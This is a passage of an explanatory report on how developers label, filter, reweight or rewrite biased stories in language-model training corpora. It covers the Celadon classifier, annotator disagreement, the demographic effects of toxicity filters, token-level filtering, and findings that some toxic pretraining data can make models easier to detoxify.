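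Llama was too slow to label the whole corpus. On one powerful graphics processor, it needed 3.4 hours to label 100,000 passages, while Celadon needs five minutes. The cultural part of the collection contains about 550 billion words (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025, *Common Corpus*). If a passage has 400 words, labelling that part on one processor would take more than five years with Llama, but only about seven weeks with Celadon.

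Celadon has about 140 million parameters and a separate output for each dimension. It learned from some 640,000 of Llama's labelled passages, about half of which had a score above 0 on at least one dimension. Even so, high scores were rare, and a classifier can keep its loss low by mostly ignoring rare scores. Arnett and colleagues therefore weighted the loss for each dimension:

L = −Σ wᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ, where wᵢ = 4 log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σ log(1 + Eₖ)

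Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct score and 0 for the other three, and pᵢ is the probability that Celadon gives to score i. Eᵢ is the number of passages that should have received score i but did not, plus the number that received it wrongly. Scores that Celadon confuses with others more often count more in training.

### What "70 to 75% accurate" means

Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on another 133,000 passages and reported a "weighted accuracy" ranging from 69.7% for disability to 74.5% for violence. They do not define the term, but their results match a simple average of Celadon's rates of agreement with Llama at each of the four scores. For race and origin, Celadon agreed with Llama on 97.7% of the passages that Llama had scored 0, 62.3% of those scored 1, 69.6% of those scored 2 and 64.0% of those scored 3, which average to the reported 73.4%.

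Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. It was 98.5% for disability, but a program that answered 0 every time would have achieved about 98%.

Some of the mistakes matter more than others. For race and origin, Llama gave 2,565 passages a 3, the worst score. Celadon gave 544 of them, about a fifth, a 0, which means it detected no bias.

All of these figures measure agreement with Llama, and agreement with people could be better or worse. For example, if Celadon agreed with Llama on 73% of passages and Llama agreed with careful readers on 80%, Celadon could agree with the readers on anywhere from 53% to 93%. The figure would be 53% if Celadon differed from Llama only where Llama agreed with the readers, and 93% if Celadon corrected all of Llama's errors. Only a test against people's labels would show the actual figure, and Arnett and colleagues write that they could not afford to have people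 check all the labels.

### Mistakes in the labels that Celadon learned from

The published examples suggest that such a test would find plenty of errors, some of them in the human labels. One newspaper passage describes Southern towns where Black people do all the manual work, and criticises the white people who live off them. The annotators gave it a 2 for race, although their explanation calls the passage objective and critical, which fits the definition of 0. The grocery brawl has a score of 0 for origin in one appendix and 2 in another. Three explanations mention an offensive word for a Chinese man that is not in the passages, presumably because somebody copied the explanation from another entry.

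Some of Llama's labels rest on misreadings. In one article, the writer complains that Southerners get too few federal posts, and predicts that President Harrison will blame a shortage of suitable white men in the Southern Republican party. Llama treated this predicted excuse as the writer's own opinion and described the article as contemptuous of Southerners. The writer also resents the appointment of Black officials, so the score of 3 for race may be right, but half of the reasoning is wrong. In a story corpus, the same mistake would attribute a character's outburst to the narrator.

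Llama also gave a 3 for religion to an article about Utah, partly because the article calls non-Mormons "Gentiles", which was how Mormons referred to them. It gave a 3 for violence to a story about police trying to stop a terrorist plot, on the grounds that the story describes terrorists planning attacks. The criterion in the prompt was whether a text promotes violence or describes it uncritically. Llama was instructed to write each score before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the score.

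That police story supposedly comes from a collection of American newspapers that ends in 1963, yet its villain "has been radicalized online". Another sample breaks off into a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model must have written at least parts of these texts, probably the one that Pleias used to repair scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their repair model can end up rewriting badly damaged text. Some of the labels therefore describe prejudice that no historical author expressed.

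Newer language models would probably avoid several of these mistakes. But a much newer model can still disagree with human reviewers about how a story portrays its characters, as Muthukumarana and colleagues' test on bedtime stories showed.

### Turning scores into treatments

To choose a treatment, Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores:

- A passage with a total of 0 to 3 and no single score above 2 stays as it is.
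- A passage with a total of 4 to 6 stays in the corpus with a content warning, which Llama writes. So does a passage whose total of 3 comes from a single dimension.
- A passage with a total of 7 or more goes to Llama for rewriting.

On a page from an old adventure novel, the narrator might call the islanders children who need a master (2 for race and origin), mock their gods (2 for religion), and mention in passing that the captain had one of them whipped (1 for violence). The scores total 5, so the page would stay in the corpus with a warning.

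A page from a war story in which a sergeant screams at his men to kill the wounded scores 3 for violence and 0 for everything else. This page also gets a warning, even though its total is only 3, because all three points come from one dimension. If Celadon had given it a 2 for violence, the page would have stayed unchanged. If Llama classifies a passage as harmless after all, the developers keep its explanation with the text because they believe such explanations are also useful in training.

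The rule depends as much on the number of prejudices in a passage as on their severity. No dimension can contribute more than 3 points, so a passage can reach 7 only by scoring on at least three dimensions. A pamphlet that preaches racial hatred and calls for killings, scoring 3 for race and 3 for violence, totals 6 and keeps its original wording. The narrator's remark about hill people would get a warning if it scored 3 and nothing if it scored 2. Arnett and colleagues deliberately chose lenient thresholds because they had little text to spare, wanted to preserve its historical character, and expected both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive at times.

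Rewriting can also do damage. In an example published with the rewriting prompt, the passage about Southern towns loses all mention of race. The rewrite replaces "whites" and "blacks" with landowners and laborers, which turns a criticism of racial division into a complaint about idle landowners. The passage would not have qualified for rewriting based on its human scores, but it shows what happens when a label confuses criticism of a prejudice with the prejudice itself.

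Pleias has trained language models on the treated corpus, but its published results do not isolate the treatment's effect. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons* says the company added warnings to its pretraining data, rewrote about 1% of it, and hoped to provide evidence of the effect later. The company's other accounts differ. Stasenko and Langlais' *Announcing Common Corpus* describes a pipeline that removes or rewrites harmful text, and Pleias' *They Said It Couldn't Be Done* mentions only removal, so it is unclear how many flagged passages the models saw, and in what form.

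The last of these announcements also gives test results. Given prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the smallest Pleias model produced it 22.9% of the time, compared with 37.4% for a competitor of similar size. For a larger pair, the rates were 32.4% and 41.4%. The people judging the output did not know which model had produced it. But the competitors were trained on different text, and Pleias reported no model trained on the same corpus without the treatment, so the lower rates could come from the treatment or from training on old books instead of web pages. The later paper by Langlais and colleagues reports no test of toxicity or bias.

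### Labels from the authors themselves

On Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, writers, who know their stories best, tag them with warnings about content that might upset readers. They choose their own wording, so the tags come in a huge number of variants. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, sorted 41 million tags into 36 standard warnings and compiled a dataset of a million labelled works.

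An earlier project had trained classifiers to predict the most common type of warning, violence. Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, reported F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9. F1 combines precision P, the share of predicted warnings that are right, with recall R, the share of the authors' warnings that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Across all 36 warnings, Wiegmann and colleagues' classifier scored only about 0.5, the score a classifier would get if half of its warnings were right and it found half of the authors' warnings. It had particular trouble finding rare warnings.

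Warnings about prejudice are relatively rare. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a dataset from the same site in which 42,084 works carry a warning for violence, 8,392 for homophobia, 1,606 for sexism, 1,159 for racism and 326 for classism. Sexism probably appears in more works than the warnings suggest, because authors can only warn about what they notice. A writer may well tag a story for sexism because a cruel guard calls the heroine a stupid girl, but one whose heroines always wait to be rescued probably sees nothing to tag.

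Authors attach warnings to content they know is upsetting, and many of the tagged stories may condemn the prejudice they depict. A developer who removed every story with a racism warning could lose much of the fiction about resisting racism and keep stories whose authors never noticed the racism in them. The warnings are more useful for finding stories that depict prejudice, which a developer could use to test whether a classifier can tell depiction from endorsement.

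### How often readers disagree

A warning on a whole work of fan fiction, which can be as long as a novel, does not identify the passage that prompted it. To find such passages, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, used keyword lists to pick out 4,135 five-sentence passages from the fan fiction corpus. Three annotators then judged whether each passage needed a particular warning, such as death, war, racism or misogyny. They worked from a definition and two examples, imagined a reader who had suffered from what the warning covered, and could discuss unclear cases at weekly meetings.

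The annotators still disagreed a great deal. At least one of the three wanted a warning on 1,901 passages, or 46% of the total. Only one annotator wanted a warning for 935 of these, and all three wanted one for 353.

Simple percentages can hide disagreement of this kind. The first and second annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time, which sounds respectable. But the first said yes to 21% of the passages and the second to 28%, so they would often both have said no by luck. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

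0.21 × 0.28 + 0.79 × 0.72 ≈ 0.63

of the passages. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered, which here is (0.76 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.36. A related measure for all three annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35. Racism had the highest value, 0.52, and many of its passages contained strong slurs. Misogyny and ableism had 0.25 and homophobia 0.24.

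Part of the disagreement came from differences in sensitivity. One annotator wanted a warning on 9% of the violence passages, and the other two on 25% each. For misogyny, the rates were 31%, 30% and 14%. If a developer had hired only the annotator with the 14% rate, the corpus would have appeared to contain about half as much misogyny as it would have with either of the others.

Lo, Stranisci and colleagues (2025), in *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian*, cite earlier studies in which annotators' ethnicity and personal or linguistic background affected what they perceived as hate speech or stereotypes. Their own study also found disagreement over what a stereotype means. They took 1,022 Italian tweets and headlines that earlier annotators had marked as stereotypical, and asked five researchers to copy out the offending words and state the stereotype in a simple sentence.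 Three of the researchers then sorted the recurring stereotypes into ten categories of their own and merged these into five.

All three researchers had a category for danger, but one included the spreading of disease in it, another theft and cheating, and the third invasion. One put the statement "they are nomads" under "Privileged", another under "Different from us" and the third under "Invader". The resulting corpus, Open-Stereotype, keeps all these versions. Some disagreement was inevitable because the researchers invented their own categories, but a fixed list would have hidden that they understood the same words as different accusations.

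### Grading by comparison

Annotators disagree partly because they have to label passages as either biased or not, although bias comes in degrees. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, points out odd labels in two popular sets of test sentences. One set labels "The musician was very creative" as a stereotype. It labels "Those suits can only be made by the Chinese tailor" as the opposite of a stereotype, because the sentence is paired with one about an Italian tailor. Most readers would probably find the second sentence more stereotypical.

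Liu asks annotators to compare sentences instead of judging each one on its own. An annotator sees four sentences and picks the most and the least stereotypical. If A is the most and D the least, these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Liu collected judgements on 8,799 such groups, drawn from 2,976 sentences, and used a ranking algorithm to turn them into a score for each sentence between −1 and 1. Scores calculated separately from each of the two annotators' judgements had a correlation of 0.90. A language model trained on the scores could predict them for new sentences with a correlation of 0.81.

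The agreement is much better than for the fan fiction warnings, but the task is easier because Liu's sentences are short, online workers wrote them to express stereotypes or their opposites, and Liu had removed the most violent and openly racist ones. Two people can rank sentences identically and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. Graded scores are most useful to a developer for deciding which passages to examine first, but somebody still has to choose the score at which treatment begins.

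### One agreed label, or all the votes?

The main argument for one agreed label is that a developer must either treat a story or leave it alone. Wiegmann and colleagues describe two ways of labelling, a distinction they take from earlier research. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes a definition of bias and trains annotators to apply it regardless of their own opinions. Descriptive labelling asks for the annotators' own judgements and accepts that they will differ. Prescriptive labelling makes errors easier to identify, since a label can contradict the written definition, as the label of 2 for the passage about Southern towns did. It also lets outsiders see whose definition the developer used and object to it.

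A majority vote is a poor substitute for such a definition. It discards the 935 fan fiction passages on which only one annotator wanted a warning. Some of those votes were surely mistakes, but others may have come from the one person who recognised an insult. Storing every vote keeps both kinds, and developers need to check for careless annotation whether they store the votes or take a majority.

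Cost limits how many votes a developer can collect. Annotators in the fan fiction study averaged 33 seconds per passage. At that speed, three human votes on each of the 2 million passages in ToxicCommons would take about 55,000 hours. Running one language model several times is cheaper, but it may not reproduce the range of human opinion. When Lo and colleagues had an Italian model classify stereotypes repeatedly, its answers were consistently skewed toward the same few labels. A more promising method is to collect several votes on a sample and train a classifier to predict each annotator's vote separately. Wiegmann and colleagues cite a study of hate speech and emotions in which predicting separate votes worked as well as predicting a single label.

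A developer can both give annotators a written definition and keep their individual votes, requiring more votes for drastic treatments than for mild ones, because an unnecessary rewrite destroys part of a story while a needless content warning does little harm. With the fan fiction votes, a developer could attach a warning to the 46% of passages that at least one annotator flagged, and consider rewriting only the 9% that all three flagged. A majority label would select the same 23% for both treatments.

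## What is lost when flagged stories are removed?

Removing a flagged story is the simplest way to treat it, and developers of large models already remove web pages by the million. Almost everything known about the effects of removal comes from those pages. Developers filter them for toxicity, sexual content, low quality or dangerous knowledge, not for stereotypes in fiction, so the effects on a story corpus must partly be inferred.

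### How filters choose what to delete

The crudest filter is a list of banned words. Google researchers used one to build C4, a large collection of web pages from 2019. They deleted every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list removed less than 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430.

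Long texts are more likely to contain a banned word just because they have more words. If banned words turned up at random once in every 50,000 words, a 500-word page would have a 1% chance of containing one, and a 100,000-word novel would have an 86% chance.

The amount of text a classifier removes can depend heavily on the chosen threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the toxicity detector Perspective to a version of C4 without the word list. This removed 5% of the data at a threshold of 0.9 and 39% at 0.3.

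Quality filters also use a classifier, but it learns to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or published books, from random web pages. The developer then deletes pages that look too different from the reference collection. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a filter like the one for GPT-3 on works that had won a Pulitzer Prize, an American award for journalism and literature. The filter favoured nonfiction and longer fiction over poetry and plays. In a story corpus, such a filter would reduce the number of ballads and verse tales, regardless of how they portray people.

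Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to detect a document's outlook instead of its vocabulary. They wrote trigger phrases that sum up the views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." A language model that had already trained on the unfiltered data then read the beginning of each document, followed by a trigger phrase, and calculated

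log p(t | d)

where t is the trigger phrase and d is the excerpt. A high value means that the phrase is a likely continuation, which suggests that the document shares its outlook. After applying a word list, the researchers deleted every document that scored above −4.0 on any trigger phrase, and the dataset shrank by 3.7%.

For example, "Hill people are thieves" is a natural continuation of the miller's tale when the narrator has just said much the same, but a surprising one after the miller has begged the pedlar's pardon. However, the excerpt and the trigger phrase together could have at most 384 tokens, so in a longer tale the filter would process the page on which the miller shouts but not the one with his apology.

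Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample of the documents. Of the documents the method proposed to delete, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% explained or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Of those it proposed to keep, 0.7% were harmful and 0.8% explained or opposed harmful views. The ranking was therefore good at picking out harmful documents, but it also picked out those that explained or opposed harmful views. For every five harmful documents removed, the developer would lose about three of these. Trigger phrases about politics worked better than those about sexism or homophobia, which is a drawback when screening fairy tales.

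Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text than models trained on data filtered only with a word list. Removal can reduce toxic output even when most of the deleted text is harmless.

### Documents, passages or tokens

Most filters delete whole documents. If a 100,000-word novel has one offensive paragraph of 100 words, deleting the novel removes 999 harmless words for every offensive one. Deleting only the paragraph keeps the rest of the novel but leaves a gap in the story. Filters can also remove even smaller pieces, down to individual tokens.

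Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology, so their experiment concerns knowledge, not bias. They trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that had learned equally little about medicine, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering.

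The likely reason is that unwanted material is often scattered through otherwise useful documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that removes whole documents could prevent this only by also deleting the English around the phrases.

They tried two forms of token filtering. One leaves the flagged tokens in the text but does not count them in the loss:

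L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

Here mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. If a developer treated the narrator's remark about hill people this way, the remark would still serve as context for the next sentence, but the model would not be trained to produce it. The other form also replaces each flagged token with a marker, so the model cannot use it even as context. This form was the more thorough of the two. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

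Token filtering suits medicine because many medical terms are easy to recognise in context. It would also suit an explicit slur or the narrator's remark, but it would remove little narrative bias, because that bias is not contained in particular tokens.

Checking the documents a word list flags before deleting them can spare harmless text with fewer resources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. A word list flagged documents with at least two suspicious technical terms, and a classifier then checked only those documents. Using the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents in the data for the last stage of pretraining. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it classified almost half of the flagged documents as acceptable. Running the classifier took less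 than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

This experiment did not test the removal of bias either. A developer of a story corpus could copy the design, using a word list to find candidate passages and a better reader to judge them. This would keep many harmless stories from being removed, but it would not find more biased ones, because the word list would miss stereotypes expressed in ordinary words, so the reader would never see them.

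### Who disappears with the deleted text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) examined which people disappear from a dataset when it is filtered. They first read 55 technical reports on English-language models and datasets, and identified eight approaches to keeping out harmful text. Besides the filters already described, these included blacklists of websites, human reviewers and unspecified "safety policies". The reports on several well-known models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any such filtering. Developers had also become less open over time, and recent reports often described the filters in only a sentence or two.

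They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, that records their gender and origin. The average sample had 128,025 mentions of people in the database, two thirds of them Western men. The researchers' other category of origin, "post-colonial", includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

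| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
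| Resemblance to OpenWebText, pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

For each of the five filters that target harmful text, one of the two groups of women had the largest loss. With Perspective, the difference is too small to mean much, but C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornography probably explains part of this gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad.

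C4's word list had little effect on the overall balance of women and men. In the table, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before the list was applied and 21.2% after, so they were already underrepresented before any filtering. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, and the one based on OpenWebText raised women's share to 24.7%.

Which text is removed depends heavily on the filter. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about a quarter of the sentences flagged by either were flagged by both. Perspective flagged only 459, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of these. Two developers who both say they "removed toxic content" may therefore have removed largely different text.

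The quality filters were less likely to delete sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged than to delete other sentences. The filter based on Wikipedia deleted 15% of all sentences but less than a tenth of the flagged ones. The filter based on OpenWebText deleted 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. This fits with a finding by Longpre and colleagues, who trained models on C4 after removing low-quality pages. The models answered questions better but also produced more toxic text.

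Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with an entry in their database, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than others. A sentence about an unnamed Honduran nurse or the miller's daughter would not count. Their benchmark shows how filtering affects mentions of real people on web pages, but filtering could affect invented characters more or less. They also did not train any models on the filtered samples.

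### Text by and about minorities

Filtering can also remove ways of writing, a loss that looking at names does not reveal. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model based on 60 million tweets and American census data. C4's word list had removed 42% of the pages that the model judged most likely to be in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A dialect model built on tweets can misjudge web pages, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. After filtering, African American English accounted for only 0.07% of C4's pages.

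In a sample of 100,000 of the deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups of pages on largely sexual themes. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned any of the other identities Dodge and colleagues checked. They read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

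*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open datasets still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined 72,659 web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within this set, C4's list of sexual words had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 61.4% of those that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages do not show how much of all writing about each group a filter would delete.

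Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the study and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged, including one from a review that praises two characters, "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". The researchers chose many of the 500 sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

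### What a story corpus would lose

None of these studies measured losses in fiction, but the words that triggered the filters suggest which stories could be lost. The most frequent matches for C4's list in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples included "ass" and "dick". Fairy tales often use "ass" to mean a donkey, and a filter that ignores capital letters would also delete "Dick Whittington and His Cat". The slur list's most frequent matches included "slave", "dykes" and even "married to". If that list were applied to whole documents, it could delete a Dutch tale about sea dykes, along with any story in which a princess is married to a prince.

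Victims' testimony is at risk of removal because victims repeat what people said and did to them. The slur list would flag Harriet Jacobs's autobiography, *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), because of its title. The students who read web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues gave first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16 of the sentences.

Historical fiction has the same problem. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* uses one racial slur more than 200 times, and its plot centers on a white boy's decision to help a man escape from slavery. A document filter would remove the whole novel. A token filter could remove only the slur, which would keep the boy's decision in the training data without training the model to write the slur, but would leave some 200 gaps in the text.

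Even a classifier that checks whether a narrator endorses cruelty can wrongly flag satire. In *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and he never retracts the suggestion. The classifier will label this as endorsement, because the condemnation comes from readers recognising that Swift does not mean it.

The meaning of a reclaimed word depends on who is speaking. C4's list includes a variant of a racial slur that, as Dodge and colleagues note, people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Filtering by a word list cannot account for the speaker, so it will delete a novel whose Black characters use the word among friends. Some of the deleted fiction will be by writers whose dialect is already rare in the data.

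Villains are a special case because readers expect them to behave badly. If a filter deletes whole stories, those that remain will mostly have mild villains. If it deletes only passages, it can break the link between an offence and its consequences. In the Grimms' *Snow White*, the queen tries to murder a child and is later forced to dance to her death in red-hot shoes at a wedding. If the attempted murders were removed, a model would be trained on a version that gives no reason for her punishment.

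Together, these losses can create a worse bias than the one the developer set out to remove. Suppose again that twelve of ten thousand tales mention hill people. In eight of them somebody calls hill people thieves, and in five of those eight the accuser turns out to be wrong. A filter that flags the accusation deletes all eight, but keeps every tale in which a brother rescues his helpless sister. The share of tales with hill people falls from 0.12% to 0.04%. Giving the four remaining tales more weight could restore that share, but it wouldn't bring back the five tales in which the accuser was wrong.

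Toxicity filters are particularly likely to remove books. Longpre and colleagues compared the sources in the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers, code and other text. The books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content, but were also among the texts with the highest quality scores. When the researchers trained a model without the books, which made up 7% of the data, its toxic output fell by 6.2%. But its average score on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, and its score on common-sense questions fell by 6.5%. Removing academic papers took out almost twice as much text but did not lower the average score. The experiment does not separate fiction from other books, and the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

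### Does a model need bad text to recognise it?

Removing flagged stories may also make a model's behaviour harder to correct later, because a model trained on text without insults might fail to recognise one in what it reads or writes.

In an early study, Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on C4 after removing toxic pages at different thresholds, then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic language and tested how well it recognised new ones. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxic language. The model that recognised it best was trained on data with the least toxic pages removed instead. The loss of data from heavy filtering cannot fully explain the poorer recognition, because removing the least toxic pages also cut the data, by 8%, and still improved recognition.

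Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this complication by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% across the models, in steps of five percentage points.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

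Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for, say, anger, then pushing a model away from toxicity will also make it worse at writing angry characters. In a tiny artificial model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

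The language models' results were consistent with this idea. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal numbers detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without any. The more important test was whether the toxicity was easier to suppress. Li and colleagues tried several methods, including steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the output on one set of prompts.

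| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful and unbiased | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering is the fairest comparison because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 2.63 and 2.65. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again at higher shares.

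### How far the argument applies to stereotypes

Experiments on removing knowledge provide the strongest evidence against a general need for bad text. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. Models that had never seen the medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of it.

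But neither group thinks this refutes the findings on toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly combines familiar words in hostile ways, so unfamiliarity doesn't help the model recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive, which don't require precise knowledge. They suspect that exposure to bad text is useful only for controlling propensities.

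On this view, stereotypes are more like toxicity than like medicine. "Hill people are thieves" contains no rare words, and a model never trained on that sentence could still produce it from other text about hills, strangers and theft. The success of filters for biology therefore does not refute the case for exposing models to stereotypes in training. But that case has not been tested on stereotypes in stories, since both studies that support it measured toxicity.

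Even if the argument holds for stereotypes, a developer need not keep every flagged story. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a moderate amount of toxic text worked better than a large amount, and a filter is likely to miss some biased stories anyway. Before any later treatment, their model trained with 4chan text was also more toxic than the one trained without it, which matters if a developer releases a model that anyone can run without those treatments.

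A model can learn about a prejudice from text that doesn't endorse it. The tale of the miller's apology refutes the accusation it contains, while abuse on 4chan rarely comes with a refutation. None of these studies compared the two kinds of text. If such tales teach a model to recognize prejudice as well as abusive posts do, the best material for that purpose is the testimony, historical fiction and other stories of resistance that crude filters delete. A developer who also wants to keep stories that endorse the prejudice could attach a control tag to them.

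## Can biased stories be given less weight, or be balanced by others?

Removal is the extreme case of a more flexible treatment. A developer can give each text i in the corpus a weight wᵢ and train the model to reduce

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the model's loss on text i. Ordinary training gives every text a weight of 1. A weight of 0 removes the text, a weight of 0.5 halves its influence, and a weight of 2 is like including it twice.

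In the earlier example of a thousand sentences, a prince defeats the dragon in 900 and a princess does in 100. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted shares. Halving the weight of the prince sentences makes them count as 450 against 100, so the model still learns to write "prince" 82% of the time. The prince sentences would need a weight of 1/9 to make the two words equally likely.

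Weights can only change the balance among stories that the corpus already contains. If a brother rescues his sister in every tale, reweighting the tales cannot add one in which a sister rescues her brother. A weight on a whole tale also affects everything in it, so doubling the weight of a tale for its brave heroine also doubles the weight of its portrayal of hill people as thieves.

### Reading a story less often, or learning less from it

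A developer can give a story a tenth of its normal influence by having the training program pick it a tenth as often, or pick it as usual and multiply its loss by 0.1. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the two methods are equivalent if the program calculates the loss on the entire dataset before each adjustment to the model. Real programs adjust the model after each small random batch, so the methods differ. With weighted losses, most batches contain no heavily weighted text, and those that do cause large adjustments.

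Li and colleagues trained translation models on 56 million pairs of English and Czech sentences and only 600,000 of English and Romanian. They gave Romanian extra influence by either weighting its losses more heavily or sampling it more often. The size of the adjustments to the model varied more with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with sampling (0.62). Sampling taught the model Romanian faster, but heavy sampling could make it overfit, learning the few Romanian examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. The researchers got good results by sampling the rarer language heavily at first and later returning to the natural proportions.

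Their experiments were about languages, and about raising the influence of rare text. When the goal is to lower the influence of flagged stories, sampling and loss weighting probably differ mainly in how many of the stories the model trains on. Suppose a model goes through its corpus once, and the developer samples 1,000 flagged stories at a tenth of the normal rate. The model will train on only about 100 of them. With a loss weight of 0.1, it trains on all 1,000 and learns a little from each, including any rare dialects and settings, but this takes ten times as much computing power for the same total influence.

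### A cap on negative passages

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM (2025) developed a down-weighting method for web text. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, they point out that a phrase like "protesting racist white police officers" is harmless in a news article, but that a large number of such phrases can promote a stereotype. They therefore remove only some of these sentences.

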